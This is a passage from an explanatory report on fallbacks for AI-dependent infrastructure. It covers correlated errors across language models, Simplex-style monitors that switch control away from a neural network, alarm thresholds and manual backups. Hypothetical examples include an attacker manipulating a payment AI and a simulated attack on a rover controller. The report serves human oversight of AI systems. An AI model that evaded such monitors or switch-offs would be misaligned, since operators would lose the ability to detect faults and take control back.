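The Pentagon also chose to give up Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a federal judge blocked the wider campaign against Anthropic in August 2026 but left the military free to pick another supplier. A month later, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

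The Pentagon's stated objection was to a supplier that could restrict how the military used its software, not to Claude's answers. It is hard to find public examples of infrastructure operators switching off AI because they doubted its answers, perhaps because they have little reason to announce such doubts.

Such a decision is harder than responding to an outage because the operator must act on a suspicion. Suppose the payment company from the earlier example suspects that an attacker has manipulated its AI. If the suspicion is correct, leaving the AI on will cost $20 million a day in stolen money. If it switches the AI off and has no fallback, it must stop all transfers, which costs $4 million a day. Switching off makes sense if:

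probability of manipulation × $20 million > $4 million

The company should therefore wait until it thinks manipulation is more than 20 percent likely. A fallback that can handle half the transfers reduces the cost of switching off to $2 million a day, so the company can act once it thinks manipulation is more than 10 percent likely.

At a probability of 15 percent, a company without a fallback would leave the AI on and accept an expected loss of $3 million a day. With a fallback, it would switch the AI off and lose $2 million a day. The fallback saves an average of $1 million a day even though nobody would record an outage, so a calculation based only on outages will undervalue the fallback.

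The figures are invented, and a real company would also have to consider the harm of false alarms. But a manager who can switch off the AI only by stopping the whole service has a strong incentive to dismiss early warnings. A fallback keeps the service running while the AI is offline, which makes it practical to investigate a warning that may turn out to be false.

### Whether competition solves the problem

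Bengio and colleagues warn that reliance on a few AI models creates single points of failure, where one fault could affect several sectors at once. The market is concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the large language models that businesses connected to their own software in late 2025.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a shared weakness from a cascade. A water company and a hospital that use the same faulty model share a weakness, so both may fail at once. A cascade occurs if the water company's failure forces the hospital to close. The hospital could avoid the shared weakness by choosing a different AI supplier, but losing its water supply could still force it to close.

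The opposing view is that competition makes AI less of a single point of failure than GPS, since a customer can switch to another company. The Pentagon's experience partly supports this. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because another company might take the lead at any time. He also said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

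Michael was defending his own department's decision, so his account is not neutral evidence about quality. When the phase-out began, ExecutiveGov reported that Axios's sources doubted Grok could fully replace Claude. But the military found other suppliers, and competition helps when a customer has months to switch.

It helps less in a sudden outage, because the remaining companies may not have enough computing capacity. Suppose the three leading companies have equal shares of that 88 percent, or about 29 percent each. If one failed and all its customers moved, the rest of the market would have to handle about 41 percent more work:

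29.3 ÷ 70.7 = 0.41

GPS also has competitors, such as Galileo, which are free to use. Someone whose receiver already picks them up is better prepared to lose GPS alone than a hospital with a single AI contract is to lose its supplier.

The hospital could narrow the gap by keeping a second company's model connected, approved and tested. A second model would also help if a supplier retired a model or closed the hospital's account. But separately built models may share weaknesses, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and if both models run in distant data centres, neither will help when the hospital's own internet connection fails.

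## What makes a fallback independent

The value of a second model, or any other fallback, depends on how often it fails along with the main system. Even a small share of common-cause failures makes a joint failure far more likely than if the two systems failed independently.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a main channel and its fallback each fail once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion when somebody needs the channel to work. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, both channels fail on the same demand once in 10,000:

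0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that 10 percent of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both. Those causes alone stop both channels on one demand in 1,000. The remaining failures still coincide now and then by chance, which adds 0.009 × 0.009:

0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

Both channels now fail together about once in 930 demands, nearly eleven times as often as before.

Engineers call this the beta-factor model. The Greek letter β stands for the fraction of a channel's failures that it shares with the other channel, and p for the chance that a channel fails on any one demand:

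chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both channels fail once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 demands |
| 1 percent | 5,050 demands |
| 10 percent | 930 demands |
| 50 percent | 200 demands |
| All | 100 demands |

Like the hospital's third grid cable, a third channel of the same kind would barely help. If β is 10 percent and the shared causes disable all three channels, the service still stops about once in 1,000 demands. Keeping two channels and cutting β to 1 percent would reduce stoppages to a fifth of that rate.

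The model is crude because it assumes that both channels are equally reliable and that a shared cause of failure always disables both. It also needs a value for β. Engineers can estimate one for pumps and valves from years of maintenance records, but a hospital that has just adopted an AI system has no such records. The best substitute comes from experiments in which researchers gave several programs or models the same task and counted how often they failed together.

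### Knight and Leveson's experiment and its AI replication

Software engineers once hoped to bring β close to zero with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent of one another.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately but used the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program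 they had already checked thoroughly.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 tests with multiple failures, a tenth of the actual number.

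About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, more than one student looked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Some programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. One explanation they offered is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

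Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. Their original conclusion was modest. They had tested a single small program, and they wrote that the method might still work, though less well than a theory based on independence predicts.

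*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, in place of the students. The agents worked from the 1986 specification, using 23 models between them and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the agent or the programming language did not eliminate the shared failures.

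Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful. They formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad program accounts for much of that improvement. It failed 10,469 times, and the average for the other 47 programs was already about 173:

(48 × 387.44 − 10,469) ÷ 47 ≈ 173

Voting among three programs protects well against a mistake that only one of them makes, but it cannot help when two make the same mistake. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

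### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The coding agents wrote ordinary programs, whereas an AI-dependent service relies on a model's own answers. Several teams have measured how much different models' errors overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected from random choices among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An operator who buys the two best models on the market may therefore get a pair with unusually similar faults.

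The pattern was even stronger in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote got only 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model, because the majority often chose the same wrong answer.

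Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By Kohli's calculation, the nine models together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Many of the models in these studies are now old, but newer ones also fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong (5.2 percent). The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was about 2 percent, so a study of pairs can underestimate how often a whole group fails. These 17 cases are a small sample, and they would include any problem whose official answer is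 wrong.

Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on which models and questions a researcher picks, and on how much agreement the researcher would expect from independent models. Many models will miss a hard question even if they have no special fault in common, which is a good reason not to attribute every shared error to shared training data. The cause of the error matters less to a hospital, which has no correct answer either way. Knight and Leveson took the same view of their programs, holding that the reason for a joint failure is irrelevant to someone who has to use the software.

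### Four fallbacks compared

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that turns a measured correlation into the chance of a joint mistake. For two models with the same error rate p, it becomes:

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. When errors are rare, ρ is nearly equivalent to β.

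The table applies the formula to an AI and a fallback that are each wrong once in 100 answers. The correlation for two copies of a model comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which used forecasting questions. The other two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, who had models judge whether statements were true, then read the verdicts from the models' internal activity.

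| Fallback | Error correlation | Fallback also wrong when the main AI is wrong | Both wrong once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the same model | 0.68 | 68 percent of the time | 150 answers |
| Different model from the same family | 0.36 | 37 percent | 270 answers |
| Model from another family | 0.26 | 27 percent | 370 answers |
| Fully independent system | 0 | 1 percent | 10,000 answers |

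These figures are rough. They come from different tasks and from models that erred far more often than once in 100 answers, so the correlations might not hold for a more accurate system.

A second copy of an AI model protects against a broken server, or against a fire if it runs in another building. It gives little protection against wrong answers. Copies sometimes disagree because models choose their words partly at random, but ten copies in the forecasting study were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy working alone.

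**Another provider's model** can cover an outage or a closed account, but it is a weaker and less reliable safeguard against wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, far above the 0.26 in the table. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second method of reading the models, the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

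Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5 to 29 percent. A hospital should therefore test its two chosen models on its own cases rather than assume that different brands have different faults.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reliability improves when programs written by LLMs are combined by majority vote. Five programs, mostly from different models, achieved 44 percent of the gain that would have been possible if their failures were independent, compared with 24 percent for five programs from one model.

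The programs failed together even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. A service is likely to need its fallback in unusual conditions, so tests on routine cases will make a second model look more independent than it is.

**Fixed-rule software** reaches its answers by a different method from AI. Suppose a payment company's fallback stops every transfer above $10,000 to a new account. The rule works just as well when an attacker has manipulated the AI, but a thief who sends $9,900 gets through. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes this point about the tools that check software for security flaws. Their rules can catch only the kinds of flaw that the rule writers had in mind.

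Rules and AI can also share a bad instruction. If the company wrongly lists a fraudulent business as trusted, both may approve its transfers. None of these experiments paired a language model with fixed rules, so the case for rules rests on how they work, not on a measured correlation between their errors and the model's.

**Trained people** can handle cases that the rules don't cover. They also share mistakes with one another, as the students' programs showed. Kohli estimates that human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, more than the models' two but far fewer than if they were fully independent. For a fallback, though, the mistakes people share with the AI matter more than the ones they share with each other.

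Ghanem expects that overlap to be fairly low, because people and models learn from different material in different ways. But a fallback is independent only relative to a particular system, so the same doctor may be independent of one system and not of another. Independence is also easy to lose. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. People who see the AI's answer first tend to adopt its assumptions, so reviewers should record their own judgement before seeing it.

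Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents working together may reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. A second model should therefore not see the first one's answer.

An operator can measure how far its staff share the AI's blind spots by adapting a test that Ghanem proposes for software. Managers plant mistakes among the AI's outputs, then divide the reviewers' miss rate for the AI's mistakes by their miss rate for the planted ones. If reviewers miss 50 percent of the AI's mistakes and 20 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of 1 would suggest independence. The planted mistakes have to be as hard to spot as the AI's, or the test will measure difficulty instead.

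### Hidden links between the two channels

Two channels that work on different principles can still share an upstream dependency. CISA warned that a backup for GPS must have no GPS connection in its timing supply chain, the series of clocks it gets the time from. An eLoran station that sets its clocks by GPS would fail this test, however different its radio signal is.

Even CISA's list of alternatives to GPS needs checking in this way, because it includes phone network signals, which themselves depend on GPS time. A utility that backed up GPS with time from a phone mast could have two receivers that both depend on GPS.

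A short test may not reveal that a backup depends on GPS. When GPS disappears, a clock that normally follows it drifts from the correct time only gradually. If it drifted by half a microsecond a day, it would take three days to exceed the 1.5 microseconds that 4G networks allow, so an engineer who disconnected GPS for an afternoon would conclude that the backup worked. A false GPS signal could make the backup wrong much sooner, because the clock would treat it as a correction.

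AI systems have similar links, starting with the computers they run on. Two AI companies may rent capacity from the same cloud company, or from different cloud companies in the same region that share a power supply. Shelby points out that the infrastructure behind the leading models is even more concentrated than the market for them, and that a single firm cannot see this from its own position. A hospital can ask both suppliers where their models run, but a supplier may later move them without telling customers.

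Fallbacks on the hospital's own premises can have hidden dependencies on outside systems too. Suppose nurses can rank patients by a printed procedure when the AI fails, but the patients' records are in a distant data centre. If a damaged cable causes the AI failure, the nurses lose access to the records as well. The damaged cable would also lock staff out of any fallback software that needs an online login.

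Staff may also reintroduce the AI themselves. If a hospital manager switches off a faulty system, doctors might put the same questions to a chatbot on their phones, and the chatbot may use the same model. The hospital would then believe it was relying on independent human judgement when its doctors were repeating the model's mistakes, only more slowly. Staff may also have absorbed those mistakes before the emergency if they learned the job from training material that the AI wrote.

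Conventional software written by AI can have this kind of link. The 48 programs that Ron and colleagues tested contained no AI when they ran, so an outage at an AI company would not have stopped them. But many had inherited the same mistake. A company that uses one model to run its fraud checks and to write the fixed rules that replace them has protected itself against an outage, but much less against the model's mistakes.

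Security flaws can carry over in the same way. Ghanem describes an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. It found that at least 62 percent of the programs were vulnerable and that every model made broadly the same errors. One attack might therefore work against both the main system and its fallback.

An operator can find these links by tracing each channel back through its software, data, network, power and staff, and looking for anything they share. The operator cannot remove every link, since a hospital's doctors and its AI both need electricity, but can choose which ones to accept. A generator might back up the shared power supply, and a daily paper copy might back up a shared patient database.

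### What US nuclear regulators require

Testing cannot prove that a fallback is independent enough for the most dangerous uses. To show with 95 percent confidence that two channels fail together less than once in a million demands, engineers would need about three million tests without a joint failure. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such extreme levels of reliability.

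The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy in 1993 that avoids the problem by assuming a shared fault will occur. A reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling, has several redundant channels so that one broken circuit does not disable it. But if all the channels run the same software, one software fault could disable the whole system.

Under the policy, a company that wants to install such a system must examine each accident in the plant's safety analysis and assume that a software fault occurs at the same time. If the fault could disable a safety function, the company must provide a diverse means of performing that function, or a different function that also keeps the plant safe. It must document why the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

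The control room also needs displays and manual controls for the critical safety functions, which must be independent of the safety computer and different from it in design. An operator's action can count as the diverse means, but the company must show that the operator would have enough time and information to take it.

The policy's main achievement is that safety does not depend on a guess at β. It also keeps the fallback relatively simple, because the diverse equipment can be of a lower grade than the main system, as long as it is good enough for the job. The harm the policy has prevented is harder to measure, because the event it guards against is too rare to count.

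The drawbacks are easier to see. A plant has to design, license, test and maintain a second set of equipment, and train its operators to use it. The extra equipment can also fail, for example by sending a false signal that shuts down a healthy reactor.

Critics in the nuclear industry have long argued that this expense, and uncertainty about what the regulator will accept, discourage plants from replacing ageing analogue equipment. They think modern digital systems would be more reliable overall, even with less diversity. If they are right, the policy reduces the risk of shared failures but prolongs the risk from ageing equipment.

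In 2023 the commissioners accepted part of this argument and allowed companies to use risk estimates to show that a particular system needs less diversity. This can save money where a failure would do little harm, but the estimates have to include a judgement of how likely a shared software fault is, a question the 1993 policy had avoided.

The approach would be harder to apply to a hospital. A reactor's fallback only has to stop the reactor and keep it cool, which takes a few well-defined actions. A hospital cannot make its patients safe by shutting down, so its fallback has to keep making medical decisions. If the regulator insisted on a different method for making them, the fallback would usually have to be trained people.

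## Detecting a fault and switching to the fallback

An operator can switch to a fallback only after noticing that the main system has failed. Jamming is easy to notice, because the GPS signal disappears and the receiver shows that it has no position. A spoofed receiver, however, keeps showing a position and time that look normal.

Detecting the loss of GPS does not guarantee a safe switch to the fallback. On the night of May 14, 2026, an air ambulance was flying from Roswell to Ruidoso in New Mexico while the military jammed GPS nearby, as official notices had warned. According to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, the pilots reported the loss about eight minutes after takeoff, and controllers gave them headings to follow. The pilots gave up on a GPS approach and asked to use the airport's instrument landing system, which guides aircraft by radio beams from the ground. But under the rules, either instrument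 approach to that runway required a local air-pressure reading, and the airport's automated weather station was out of service.

The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually. The plane hit a mountain, killing all four people on board. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. In ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), retired airline pilot John Cox says losing GPS should not by itself cause a crash. But the fallback the crew first asked for depended on a weather station that was already broken.

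### How a receiver detects spoofing

A receiver can detect spoofing by comparing GPS with something the spoofer does not control, such as a local clock. For example, a phone mast's clock might drift by at most half a microsecond a day. If GPS time jumps by 10 microseconds in a minute, the clock's drift cannot explain the difference, so the receiver rejects GPS and relies on the clock.

A careful spoofer would move GPS time slowly. A shift of 0.3 microseconds a day looks like ordinary clock drift, but after six days the error is 1.8 microseconds, more than 4G networks allow. An eLoran receiver could expose the shift sooner. After three days, the spoofer would have moved GPS time by 900 nanoseconds, while over three days in the 2020 tests, both eLoran products stayed within about 100 nanoseconds almost all the time.

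Ships can check GPS against motion sensors, which measure changes in speed and direction. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 600 metres a minute, so a receiver should reject a GPS position that moves 10 kilometres in that time. But small errors in the sensors add up, and a spoofer can hide a gradual change in the GPS position among them. eLoran's errors do not build up. If eLoran is accurate to 20 metres and its position differs from the GPS position by 500 metres, one of the two is wrong. The crew needs a third source, such as a radar measurement of the distance to a headland, to tell which.

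Because of such checks, Mason and colleagues dismissed spoofing as an argument for a new backup. They acknowledged that operators do not always install the checks, but called this a problem of design or regulation.

Events at sea since then support RAND's account of the technique, but not of how widely ships use it. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) describes Georgia Tech research covering 367,000 ships. It also mentions the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025, though the grounding alone doesn't show that spoofing caused it. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that in November 2026, jamming near the Strait of Hormuz targeted navigation systems on up to 1,000 ships a day. Shipping companies responded by retraining crews in traditional navigation.

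The problem is also large in aviation. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a working group's estimate that 41,000 flights were spoofed in a single month, though this does not show how many crews were misled. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had no defined way to detect all such radio threats in real time. RAND had recommended modest federal spending on detection as an alternative to a new backup.

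RAND was right that a country does not need eLoran just to detect spoofing. But a crew that detects spoofing is in much the same position as one whose GPS is jammed, because it still has to find its way without GPS. eLoran could help crews both detect spoofing and navigate without GPS. Inside GNSS reports that some maritime experts are considering Saudi Arabia's network for ships near Hormuz, although only ships with eLoran receivers could use it. Like the jamming of South Korea, the trouble at Hormuz does not show what a backup would be worth in the United States.

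### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have a similar arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, for machines that AI controls. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a simple controller that engineers have verified serves as the backup. A monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which it could not recover. Engineers originally devised Simplex to test complicated new controllers safely.

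The simple controller can be much less capable than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Simplex does not require the two to do the same job. A self-driving vehicle's fallback may only need to slow the vehicle down and stop it.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the method on two machines controlled by neural networks. The first was a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright, like a broom on an open hand. Its monitor takes in two angles and the speeds at which they are changing, and combines them into one number:

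instability index = xᵀPx

Here x is the list of four measurements, and P is a table of weights that the engineers calculated from the physics of the pendulum and its simple controller. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced. If the index is below 1, the simple controller should always be able to rebalance the pendulum.

The monitor checks the index every 2 milliseconds. If the index reaches 1, the monitor disconnects the neural network and sends the simple controller's commands to the motor. The monitor also checks that the network's latest command is recent, so a network that stops responding counts as a fault.

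The neural network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1. If it could return at 0.99, a small rise in the index might trigger another switch, and control could pass back and forth many times a second. In one test, a strong push led the network to drive the pendulum towards falling. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control.

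A single bad command could push the pendulum past recovery between two checks, so the monitor should act on a prediction of the next state. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because computing time was short and their limit was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also varied their model's parameters by 5 percent and sampled the edge of the safe region. They found no point from which the simple controller failed, but sampling cannot rule one out.

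Their second machine was a small rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor course. Its monitor used a laser scanner to measure the distance to walls and obstacles. As the rover got closer to one, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds. At the neural network's normal top speed of 1 metre a second, the rover would travel at most 10 centimetres in that time. A person then had to approve giving control back to the network.

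The team also simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network requested. The rover swerved more because the network had never trained at such speeds, but the monitor slowed it near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. The monitor checked only speed and distance, so it did not have to detect the attack.

These demonstrations on two laboratory machines don't establish a failure rate. Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant that reduces unnecessary switching by letting the simple controller pass information to the advanced one.

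Standards bodies have also addressed the idea. Sharma and Pursiainen cite two international documents from 2024. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the transfer of control.

### Tasks with no quick test and no safe region

Simplex needs a quick measurement of danger and a known safe state. Many AI tasks in infrastructure lack one or both.

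| AI task | What a monitor could measure | When the operator learns whether the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a power grid | Frequency and voltage | Within seconds |
| Ranking emergency patients | Later diagnoses | Hours or days, sometimes never |
| Blocking fraudulent transfers | Customers' reports | Days or weeks |
| Approving loans | Missed repayments | Months or years |

A lender could monitor something faster, such as the share of applications the AI approves. If that share jumps from 60 to 90 percent overnight, something has probably changed. But the AI could approve the usual share and still choose the wrong borrowers. Software can also estimate how uncertain a neural network is, or flag inputs unlike its training data. Nesti and colleagues mentioned both methods but did not test them.

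A safe region is even harder to define. A rover is safe when it stops, but a lender that rejects every applicant harms its customers and itself. Lenders and hospitals need a fallback that keeps making decisions. The operator has to compare the risks of those decisions with the risk of leaving the AI on.

Organizations often have a person monitor the system for faults. This works poorly if the person tends to accept whatever the computer recommends, a habit known as automation bias. In Thapa and colleagues' hypothetical grid incident, the engineer who approves a dangerous action is tired of alerts and short of time. Sharma and Pursiainen write that constant alerts can delay people's responses, and that people under stress pay attention to fewer things and cope less well with complexity. Both papers rely on scenarios and earlier research, so they explain why operators might miss a fault but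 don't measure how often they do.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Assume that a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks. The monitor catches 99 percent of faults, but it also raises an alarm in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. A million checks would produce:

100 faults × 0.99 = 99 real alarms

999,900 healthy checks × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

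99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.0098

If the monitor checks once a minute, staff will get about 14 false alarms a day and one real alarm a week. Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, so staff can easily get into the habit of dismissing them.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few faults. The table keeps the catch rate at 99 percent.

| Healthy checks that raise a false alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
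|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 91 percent |

If the catch rate rose to 100 percent and the false alarm rate stayed at 1 percent, still only about 1 percent of alarms would be real.

A second monitor can also help. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about half of the cases where both raise an alarm will be real faults. Requiring both alarms would catch 98 faults in 100 instead of 99. But the second alarm adds little information if an unusual, harmless event, such as a holiday rush, sets off both monitors.

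### When to switch

The payment company's choice about a possibly manipulated AI followed a rule that applies to any fault. An operator should switch when:

chance of a fault × harm of continuing > harm of the reduced service

The harm of continuing is the damage a faulty AI would do if it stayed on. The harm of the reduced service is what customers or patients lose while the fallback runs, whether or not the AI was faulty.

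For the payment company, running a faulty AI would do $20 million of harm a day, and using the fallback would do $2 million. After one alarm from the first monitor, the chance of a fault is about 1 percent. The expected harm of continuing is then $196,000 a day, well below $2 million, so the company should leave the AI on and investigate. After a second, independent alarm, the chance is about 50 percent and the expected harm is $9.9 million a day, so it should switch.

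Under the same rule, the rover should stop at the first alarm. A stop delays it by a few seconds, while hitting a person could be thousands of times worse. Engineers can accept 99 needless stops for each useful one if stopping does little enough harm.

The operator should therefore switch sooner when the fallback is better. If the reduced service does half a percent as much harm as a faulty AI, one alarm is enough to justify switching. At 10 percent, the operator needs a second independent alarm, and at 60 percent a third. If each extra check is a manual audit that takes a day, the operator at 60 percent will leave a faulty AI running for two days after the first alarm. Because that delay is rational, better training in obeying alarms would not remove it, but a better fallback or faster checks would reduce it.

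The calculation also needs a probability, which a hospital with a new AI system can only estimate. Working out the threshold in advance is still useful, because staff can then discuss calmly whether 10 percent is the right figure instead of deciding during an emergency how much proof they want.

Switching back to the AI requires a stricter test than switching away from it, as with the pendulum. The payment company might switch to the fallback when the chance of a fault reaches 10 percent and return only when it falls below 2 percent. If the monitor cannot check the AI while it is switched off, a lack of new alarms is weak evidence that the fault is gone. Before switching back, the company could run the AI on live transfers and check its answers without acting on them.

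### Running both channels all the time

An operator can avoid part of the switching problem by running the fallback continuously. A phone mast can receive GPS and eLoran at the same time, so the backup time source needs no warming up, and any disagreement between the two warns the operator of a possible fault.

With AI, a single disagreement is weaker evidence of a fault in the main system, because the fallback is often the one that is wrong. Suppose the payment company checks 10,000 transfers a day with both its AI, which is wrong on 1 percent, and fixed rules, which are wrong on 10 percent. If their errors are independent, only the AI will be wrong on 90 transfers and only the rules on 990. The two will disagree 1,080 times a day, and the rules will be wrong in 92 percent of those cases.

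The number of disagreements is more informative. If the AI's error rate rose to 10 percent, disagreements would rise to 1,800 a day. The company could spot that increase within a day, long before customers had reported all the fraud, but it would not notice if an attacker changed the AI's answer on only ten transfers.

The company could guard against some of those attacks by releasing a transfer only when the AI and the rules both approve it. Nobody would then have to decide when to switch, and an attacker would have to get past both. However, reviewers would have to examine about 1,000 disputed transfers every day, most of which the AI had judged correctly.

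Running both channels is harder when the fallback is a person. In the hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day, having radiologists reread every scan without the AI would cancel the savings, but one extra radiologist could reread 50 a day. If the hospital normally misses something in 2 percent of scans, the extra radiologist would find about 7 misses a week, assuming the second readings are right. If the rate rose to 6 percent, the radiologist would find about 21. The hospital would learn of the decline within about a week, too late to protect the first patients but much sooner than if it waited for their illnesses to progress.

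Continuous comparison suits tasks that leave time to check a disputed answer before acting on it. A power grid that needs a response within milliseconds leaves no time for that check, so its simple controller needs authority to overrule the AI immediately.

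## Keeping a reduced service ready: equipment, capacity and skills

An operator who detects a fault in time still needs a working fallback. With GPS, users usually lack the equipment to receive a backup signal. As CISA pointed out in 2020, a backup signal helps only people who have that equipment, and few will buy it while GPS is free.

According to a RAND estimate that CISA cites, a farm needs between 200 and 2,100 acres before GPS-guided machinery pays for itself, and about 70 percent of American farms were smaller than that. This machinery is too expensive for most farms even though it saves money every season, so a backup receiver that saves nothing until GPS fails will be even harder to sell.

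The agency saw three ways to change this. The government could offer a service at least as useful as GPS, require operators to have a second source, or encourage manufacturers to build the backup into the chips and antennas that GPS users already buy. Galileo spread because manufacturers put it on the same chips as GPS, so many people got it without choosing it. eLoran would be harder to add because an antenna made for GPS cannot pick up eLoran's 100-kilohertz signal.

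### What an AI fallback needs

A non-AI fallback doesn't need a receiver, but the operator has to keep other things ready before the AI fails. A payment company that plans to return to fixed rules and human reviewers could lose any of these things without noticing.

| What the fallback needs | How the company could lose it |
|---|---|
| Software and licences | It cancels its old fraud-checking software to save the annual fee |
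| Current data | Nobody updates the old software's customer lists after the AI takes over |
| Staff | Reviewers leave and the company does not replace them |
| Authority to act | Only one director may switch off the AI, and nobody can reach that director at night |

Customers would notice none of these losses while the AI worked, and the first three would save money.

Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby counts it as a control only if the company employs enough people to do the work, and those people can still do it without the AI and practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" if the company has closed the manual process.

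In one of Shelby's invented examples, a financial firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. The firm still has a call centre that could take over, but the better the assistant works, the more tempting it is to cut the call centre's staff. In another, a firm replaces its rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. Shelby suggests that it might keep a set of rules and maintain them. Criminals change how they operate, so rules that nobody has updated for two years will miss newer methods.

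Clear authority is easy to overlook because it costs no money to maintain. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid incident in which the response is slow because people are unsure whether the AI's vendor or the grid company is responsible. An operator can settle this in advance by writing down who may switch off the AI at any hour and who takes over its decisions.

### The radio beacons that the FAA kept

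In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did keep one backup for GPS in working order, a smaller version of the country's main air navigation network from before GPS. The network is made up of VORs (very high frequency omnidirectional ranges), which are radio beacons on the ground that aircraft use to find their direction from each beacon. Pilots can fly from one VOR to the next, or use two to work out where they are.

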